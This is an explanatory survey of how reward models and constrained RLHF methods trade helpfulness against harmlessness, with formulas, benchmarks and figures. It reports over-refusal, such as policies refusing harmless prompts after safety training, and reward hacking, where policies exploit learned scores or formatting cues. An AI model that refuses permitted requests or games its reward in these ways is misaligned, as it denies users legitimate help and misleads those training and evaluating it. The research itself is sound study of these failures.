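Meta's results show why average scores are a poor way to check such choices. When the researchers raised the safety data from nothing to about 100,000 samples and held the helpfulness data at about 900,000, the average helpfulness score stayed flat, but the model refused more legitimate prompts. It still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a much larger share of a set of 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

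### How Safe RLHF adjusts the penalty

Dai and colleagues turned the constraint into a full training method. They fitted a reward model $r$ to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c$ to the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful responses.

A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to set one, adding a term to the loss that pushes the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and the cost of safe responses below it. This amounts to comparing each response with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly 0.

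Ideally, every response would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,y)\,] + d \le 0$$

The developer sets $d$. A value of 3, for instance, means that the average cost must not exceed −3. To solve the problem, the method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

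$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] + \lambda J_C\big]$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy learns to raise $r - \lambda c$, and then the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. Suppose the recent average cost is −1. Most responses are then probably safe, but the average is 2 points over the limit, so $J_C = 2$. The logarithm of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.08 and $\lambda$ rises to 1.083. Harm now counts for slightly more than help. If the average cost then drops to −5, $J_C$ is −2 and the next update lowers $\lambda$ to 0.993.

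*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) recorded this pattern in a related method, where the multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and then fell. A looser limit produced more helpful but less harmless responses. So the developer still chooses the trade-off by setting a limit on harm, and the algorithm finds the penalty.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The constraint alone does not explain these gains, because the researchers also collected new comparisons in every round and attacked the model themselves to find prompts for later rounds.

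A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the effect of the multiplier better. Dai and colleagues trained policies on $r - \nu c$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Values up to 0.5 or from 5 upward improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers tried nothing between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

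### What an average cost allows

A limit on the average cost still allows individual responses that nobody would accept. With a limit of −3, ninety responses with a cost of −4 can offset ten with a cost of 6. Like other scores fitted to comparisons, the cost also doesn't measure how much damage a response could do. A policy could therefore meet the limit while occasionally giving dangerous instructions.

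*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method trades off reward against cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines two of the rules, using fixed weights for goals that developers are willing to trade off and multipliers for limits they won't compromise on.

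*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the roles and maximises safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. In an experiment with two candidate responses per prompt, the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60, and the helpfulness score rose from −0.89 to the required minimum of −0.65. Both scores come from learned models, so they do not measure how often the policy complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

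No form of constraint corrects errors in the cost model. Dai and colleagues' final cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, misclassified 14.2% of responses when judging whether they were safe.

### Rules in place of a learned safety score

Small gaps in the data can cause mistakes in a learned safety score. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that adding human safety comparisons to a reward model's training data produced a policy that refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. These comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data had a refusal that raters marked down, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a badly rated refusal for every safe prompt.

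Their alternative was to write the safety standard down as short propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". During training, a language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of a response, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

This is a weighted sum. For each prompt, Mu and colleagues generated an ideal response and several flawed ones, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked them correctly. Because the total includes the helpfulness model's score, the weights can correct for that model's tendencies. They needed only 518 human-labelled responses to tune the language model's instructions.

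Mu and colleagues compared three policies. For the first two columns, researchers on the team judged responses without knowing which policy produced them. For the third, an automatic grader assessed responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Safety training | Unsafe responses | Refusals of safe prompts | Unsafe responses on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
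| None (helpfulness data only) | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human comparisons, after the fix | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

With the rules, the model refused needlessly about a fifth as often as with human comparisons, but it gave more unsafe responses. The rules score higher on Mu and colleagues' main measure, which averages success at avoiding the two kinds of error. A developer who worried mainly about rare, severe harm might still prefer human comparisons.

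The method also has to classify each prompt by the kind of response it deserves before it can apply the right rules. When the automatic labeller marked a prompt as one the model should answer, human labels agreed 85% of the time. Agreement was 90% for prompts that called for a firm refusal. A wrong label can make the method apply the wrong rules, a problem it shares with Llama 2's switch.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

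In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to reduce this dependence on classifying prompts. To show the problem, they compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model, whose training had rewarded correct refusals, fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

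Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores:

$$R(x,y) = h(x,y) \cdot s(x,y)$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe breach of the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets a score in between. The helpfulness score rewards direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal with safer alternatives. This scoring therefore rewards good refusals, unlike the reward models trained on Anthropic's early harmlessness data.

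With the lock-picking scores, the partial answer has the highest product for the harmful request (0.40, against 0.10 for refusing and 0.045 for full instructions), and full instructions have the highest for the borderline one (0.63). OpenAI's stricter policy calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, so its safety model should score the burglar's partial answer much lower. The wording of the request therefore still affects which answer scores highest, but it is no longer the only factor.

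Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe responses were more helpful. The helpfulness averages include only safe responses, so they cover somewhat different sets of responses for the two versions.

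Multiplying the helpfulness and harmlessness scores discourages common harm well, but it does not penalize a catastrophic reply more than a useless one. A reply that gives instructions for making a poison scores 0, and so does a useless but harmless reply. A one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the poison instructions lowers the average reward by at most 0.001.

Another approach to better refusals, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps a model's existing boundary between answering and refusing but steers its responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

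### When both scores rise and behaviour gets worse

Another approach combines trained models instead of scores. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four copies of a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. One learned to be helpful, one to be unhelpful, one harmless and one harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful copy's weights from the helpful copy's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, $\phi_H$, and the other pair gives one for harmlessness, $\phi_S$. The final model's weights are

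$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_H\, \phi_H + \eta_S\, \phi_S$$

A developer can change the strengths $\eta_H$ and $\eta_S$ in seconds without retraining. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with both strengths set to 1, the resulting model refused 10.1% of harmless factual questions, compared with 21.2% for Safe RLHF, but GPT-4o rated its harmlessness somewhat lower, at 8.0 compared with 8.4. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other when several vectors are added together.

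One of their variants trained the four copies by reinforcement learning against separate reward models. It scored higher than the original method on both learned helpfulness (2.5 versus 2.0) and learned harmlessness (5.9 versus 3.3), yet it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. Keeping the scores separate therefore did not expose the excessive refusals. Liang and colleagues attribute such refusals in methods of this kind to reward hacking.

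In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied why a policy can get worse as its component scores improve. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used a separate average of text quality and diversity measures.

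When the researchers maximised either reward alone, the true reward rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*. Each reward had its own proxy point, but because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the two points found separately. Stopping training early can't solve this if one reward passes its useful range before the other reaches its own.

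Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used proxy points as targets. Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each component *at* its target. A component's multiplier could become negative, which pushed its score back down when it rose above the target. The method beat the best fixed weights they found with the same number of preliminary runs, and its performance held up better when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

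In Safe RLHF, once the average cost is below its limit, the multiplier shrinks and training puts less pressure on the policy to become even more cautious. Nothing similar limits the helpfulness score, so the policy can keep raising that score after it stops tracking real helpfulness.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested only two simple rewards on a small model, and neither measured safety. Their method also needs access to the true reward to find the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, with a stronger "gold" model as the true reward. The researchers trained several policies past their turning points and used the most conservative one as the target. Finding such targets for a real assistant would require people to judge its helpfulness and safety repeatedly during training.

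## How accurate are reward models on responses unlike their training data?

Reward models trained on human comparisons typically match raters' choices only 63% to 75% of the time, even on responses like their training data. Accuracy is this low partly because raters often disagree about which response is better. A fair test on unfamiliar responses measures the drop from this baseline rather than from 100%.

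### How much raters limit accuracy

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with each group more often than the two groups agreed with each other, though only slightly more often in the case of the researchers.

A model can match raters better than they match each other because it only has to predict the majority's choice. Suppose that for every pair, 75.5% of raters would pick the same response. Two random raters then agree 63% of the time, since $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$, but a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random rater 75.5% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 63% agreement limits the model to 63% accuracy. The model's maximum accuracy is therefore between 63% and 76% when raters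 agree 63% of the time. The maximum could be higher for Anthropic's data, because crowdworkers may have agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the researchers.

More data raises accuracy slowly. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness results. It predicts 72% accuracy for a reward model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would add at most about 3.5 points.

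A reward model's rankings can contradict even the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited a small reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on several datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The model gave the higher score to the response that raters had rejected in 26% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. An earlier version, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF, did so in 43%. The extra training corrected many of these errors but also reversed the model's ranking on 8% of pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly.

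Bad labels might explain some of these errors, which can't be due to unfamiliar responses. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. When two separately trained systems disagree with the same labels, the labels are probably ambiguous or mistaken, although the systems could share a bias.

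### New prompts and new responses

A reward model's accuracy can fall on new data because the responses are unfamiliar, or because the two responses in each pair are closer in quality. Only the first is a failure to generalise, since human raters would also disagree more about close pairs. To separate these causes, the cleanest experiments keep the same pairs and change only how the responses look.

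LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested this with machine translation in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small OpenAssistant reward model and human comparisons between English summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column gives the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

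| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made calibration worse. Translation might have blurred the difference between good and bad summaries, so some of the loss could come from pairs that were harder to judge.

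LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses. Slight corruption lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became over-confident. When the corruption was heavy, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. They caution that random word changes do not represent any real shift. If real changes in a policy's writing have a similar effect, the risky responses are those that differ only moderately from the training data, because the model is over-confident about them.

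Corrupting the prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, even when every word was random. This suggests that the model judged the summaries largely without using the prompts. That shortcut works for summaries because a clear, well-formed summary is often the better one, but it would work badly for harmlessness, where the same refusal can be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

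The researchers then tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone. Their measure for two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right)$$

where a higher $S$ marks a pair as less familiar. It ranked a pair with translated responses as less familiar than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula is a poor guard against over-optimisation, however, because it treats high scores as a sign of familiarity. Two responses that each score −1 get an $S$ of 0.3, while two that each score 3 get −3.7. A policy trained to raise its scores would look more and more familiar, whatever it wrote.

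In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of new prompts and new response sources separately, on a larger scale. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models to 51,200 prompts, using preferences from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human raters. They then tested the reward models under four conditions: familiar prompts and language models, new prompts only, new language models only, and both new. The four new language models had supplied none of the training responses.

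They report accuracy for the first situation and Kendall's $\tau$ for the others. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. If there are no ties, it converts to accuracy as $(1+\tau)/2$, and the table uses that conversion.

| Reward model built on | Both familiar | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 81% | 81% | 76% | 75% |
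| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 85% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85% | 85% | 80% | 79% |

Accuracy barely changed on new prompts but fell 4 to 6 points on responses from new models. Some of that drop may come from harder pairs rather than unfamiliar responses. The 17 models that wrote the training responses ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, so many training pairs set a strong response against a poor one. The new models were all fairly small chat models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and their responses were probably closer in quality.

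Hong and colleagues trace part of the problem to how reward models compute scores. The last layer multiplies its weights by a vector of internal activations that represents the prompt and response. Bradley–Terry training can widen the gap between two scores by moving their vectors further apart, and the researchers found that the lengths of these vectors became more spread out and varied between familiar and unfamiliar data. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch:

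$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + \lambda\,\bar{r}^{\,2}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average score of all responses in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When both prompts and writers were new, the penalty raised accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points.

### What current benchmarks measure

Benchmarks use harder errors and more varied prompts than these experiments, but most do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The table compares the paper's top-scoring system, a dedicated 8-billion-parameter reward model, to a general chatbot used as a judge.

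| Test | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | Wrong answers | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | They comply with a request the model should decline | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | They drift from the question | 98.4% | 80.5% |
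| Ties | Wrong answers, set against several equally good ones | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The ties test uses requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training would push a policy to favour one correct colour for no reason.

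Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because the correct response must now beat three wrong responses instead of one. Even if each comparison is no harder than before, a model that wins 95% of them and makes independent errors would beat all three wrong responses only 86% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller because errors aren't independent: a correct response that the model badly underrates can lose all three comparisons. The rest of the drop comes from the new prompts and subtler errors in the wrong responses, but the overall drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

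The safety score is high partly because the subset only tests whether a reward model prefers refusals. Each item compares one response that declines the request with three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals could score close to 100%, much as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models did on harmful prompts.

*RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tests safety with 284 harmful requests and 157 harmless ones that only sound alarming. Hong and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, scored 95.9% on this test. A model that simply favoured refusals could not have scored that high, so Skywork separated the two kinds of request much better than Tanwar and Atanasova's small models did. However, many of the prompts came from public test sets that developers could have used in training.

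### Style against substance

RM-Bench mainly tests whether reward models can score responses on their content rather than their style. In most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. The wrong response contains a subtle error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an otherwise identical explanation that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation.

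Liu and colleagues prepared every response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. They compared each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one. A comparison is *easy* when the correct response has the more elaborate style, *normal* when the styles match, and *hard* when the wrong response is more elaborate. A model that judged only correctness would score the same on all three, while one that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

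The best reward models of 2024 fell between these extremes. Hong and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, then retrained it with their penalty on average scores.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| With the strongest penalty | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The standard model often recognised the correct response, choosing it in 74% of normal comparisons. On hard comparisons, the wrong response's style roughly offset this ability. Liu and colleagues report similar accuracy, 46.6%, for leading models on these comparisons.

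The penalty improved hard accuracy by 8 points but lowered easy accuracy by 6.5 and normal accuracy by 1.5, so the overall score did not change. The penalty seems to have made the model rely less on style without making it better at spotting errors.

A reward model is sometimes right to favor an elaborate style, because people may reasonably want a detailed answer. RM-Bench treats correctness as more important than detail, which is easy to justify when a mathematical proof is wrong but harder when a more detailed answer contains a small mistake. Revel and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF reduced the influence of style without removing it. Other features being equal, eloquent text scored 1.40 points higher than plain text before that training and 0.81 points higher afterwards. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text after training, so a difference in eloquence could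 offset more than a third of a difference in harmlessness.

### Rewording that reverses a ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models still ranked RewardBench pairs correctly after superficial changes to the text. It used 28 kinds of change that should not affect which response is better. Some applied a template, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitated ordinary noise, including typing errors and paraphrases. A third group targeted particular subjects, for example by adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of faulty code.

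In tests of ten of RewardBench's highest-ranked models, accuracy fell sharply across model types and sizes. It often dropped below 50% under the more adversarial changes, and it also fell considerably under natural ones.

Random errors only pull a reward model's accuracy towards 50%, so a model that scores clearly below 50% must be responding to some cue that consistently points to the wrong response. This is worse for a developer than guessing, because a policy can learn to produce the cue.

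In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct solution put its final answer in a box and the wrong solution put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model still recognised many correct solutions, but part of its original score had come from the formatting.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way and broke down its accuracy losses by subject. The last column shows the loss in percentage points when they only paraphrased the text.

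| Subject | Original pairs | All changes | Loss from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Accuracy on safety fell the least overall but by far the most under paraphrasing. The model may have learned particular phrases that mark dangerous requests or polite refusals, which would make its safety scores sensitive to ordinary rewording.

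Each altered pair can be compared with its original, so this experiment separates the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of harder pairs better than a new benchmark does. The separation is imperfect because a paraphrase can lose the detail that made one response better. But Wu and colleagues did not target the changes at any particular model, and they expect that an automated search for each model's weaknesses would lower accuracy further.

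### The responses that optimisation produces

Shifts towards responses that already score highly are more relevant than shifts towards translated summaries or pages of typing errors, which are unlike anything a developer would reward on purpose. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on helpfulness comparisons from three sources, which represent increasing amounts of optimisation.

| Source of the responses | Accuracy |
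|---|---|
| Early chat model | 74% |
| Mostly best-of-16 sampling from that model | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 67% |

These figures are weak evidence that reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar responses, because this one was trained on data from all three sources. The better explanation is that the pairs became harder to rank. Too little data from the trained policies may also have contributed, since they supplied less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons.

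Bai and colleagues saw the same fall in accuracy when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold. They give three reasons: sophisticated responses differ in ways that are harder to judge, the training data contains few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last reason could lower accuracy even if every predicted probability were exactly right. A Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 74% of the time when the score gap is 1.05, and 67% of the time when it is 0.71.

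In a conversation, a policy's responses become part of its later prompts. During training, Bai and colleagues' policy wrote only the next reply in conversations that earlier models had produced, but when crowdworkers chatted with the trained policy, the prompts included its own earlier replies. The reward model overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer the trained policy, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the error to this change in the conversations. Prompt shift can therefore matter more in use than it did in the experiments with translated or new prompts.

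Reward models generalize to some unfamiliar responses. Bai and colleagues' model gave clearly lower scores to harmful replies in a set of conversations with other chatbots. Nearly all its training responses came from 52-billion-parameter language models, yet its scores helped improve policies less than a fiftieth of that size.

The same study also tested the reward model on a set of comparisons from 2021 about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose correctly in 86% of the pairs but was confidently wrong about a few. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it fluently explains the Electoral College but says there are 270 electors in all and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. The real figures are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the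 fluent reply much higher.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model got the example wrong because people wrote both replies, while its training data contained only text from language models. But the mistake could also have come from the raters, since a crowdworker who didn't check the numbers might well have preferred the fluent reply too. If so, the reward model predicted its raters correctly, and more varied training responses would not have corrected the mistake unless the people labelling them also checked the facts.

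## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A very inaccurate reward model trains a poor policy, but among decent reward models, accuracy does not reliably predict which one will train the best policy. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally and ignores the size of the score gaps. Researchers also usually measure it on responses that the trained policy would not write.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

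Suppose a policy has seven equally likely responses to a prompt, with true quality from 1 to 7. Reward model A ranks six of them correctly but gives the worst one the highest score. Reward model B puts the best three on top, in the right order, but reverses the order of the other four. Each model gets 6 of the 21 pairs wrong, so both are 71% accurate. The table shows the average true quality of the response that best-of-*n* sampling returns.

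| Responses sampled | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

With two samples, model A helps slightly. With 16, the worst response appears among the samples 92% of the time, and model A picks it whenever it does. Model B's errors stop mattering because the samples almost always include at least one of the best three responses.

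Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse the policy that maximises the usual KL-penalised objective. They assume that the score depends only on true quality, and that both are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting policy's responses. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with score $u$, the optimised policy's average quality is

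$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to high-scoring responses. When $\beta$ is 0.05, the top-scoring tenth of responses carries 86% of the weight, even though the policy moves only 2 nats from its starting point.

Two reward models that each rank only 19% of pairs correctly can produce very different policies. Suppose one ranks the best tenth of responses correctly, above all the others, and reverses the order of the rest. The other ranks the worst tenth correctly, below all the others, and reverses the rest. At the same $\beta$, the formula gives an average quality of 0.84 with the first and 0.15 with the second, compared with 0.5 before training and 0.95 with a perfect reward model. Real errors don't follow true quality this neatly, but the example shows that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how good the policy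 will be.

### Early experiments

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the link between accuracy and policy quality. They built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and divided its gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

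Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO). A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, although many researchers would call correlations of this size moderate or strong. Reward models with similar accuracy also produced policies of quite different quality, which is a more serious problem for a developer.

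How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs. For PPO, it predicted best when the pairs compared a highly ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-*n*, which changed the policy's output less, pairs of middling and poor responses worked best. Calibration error was only weakly correlated with results, at 0.17 for best-of-*n* and 0.06 for PPO.

Testing safety separately added little. Accuracy on safety pairs had a correlation of 0.69 with best-of-*n* results on safety prompts, while accuracy on difficult chat pairs had a correlation of 0.71 with the same results. This may be due to the experiment's design, because random label flips make a reward model worse at everything. Real reward models have particular weaknesses, such as favoring long responses or refusals, so the experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts results.

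Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied how long they trained each one. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

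This is weak evidence that accuracy itself does harm. Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracy was 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These were barely more accurate than the best models under test, so the evaluation could have missed real improvements. The study also used only one dataset, with 3,853 training questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, but they also found that the most successful reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones, so differences in score variability may be another explanation.

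### Why correct rankings can teach slowly

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, no matter how accurately it ranks them. The paper measures how much the scores differ by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores when the policy samples responses to a prompt.

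The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Raising a response's logit makes it more likely. If the policy's average score is $\bar r$, reinforcement learning initially pushes the logit of response $y$ at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$. The squared length of the whole gradient is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \text{reward variance}$$

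because no probability exceeds 1. When the variance is low, likely responses contribute little because their scores are close to the average, and unlikely responses contribute little because the policy hardly ever writes them.

Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 raises the good answer's logit at a rate of 0.25. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them just as well but raises the logit at a rate of 0.005, 50 times slower.

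Razin and colleagues show that a small gradient cannot grow quickly during training. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. *MMR1* (2025) similarly derives that, for individual prompts, a higher reward variance guarantees a larger expected improvement.

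The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's usual responses clearly but give another policy's responses almost identical scores. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can therefore make training very slow for another. A single leaderboard cannot show which reward model is best for every policy.

They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the ArmoRM reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale because multiplying every score by a constant changes the variance.

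| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

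The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the gold model. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy than under the gold model, and sometimes fell.

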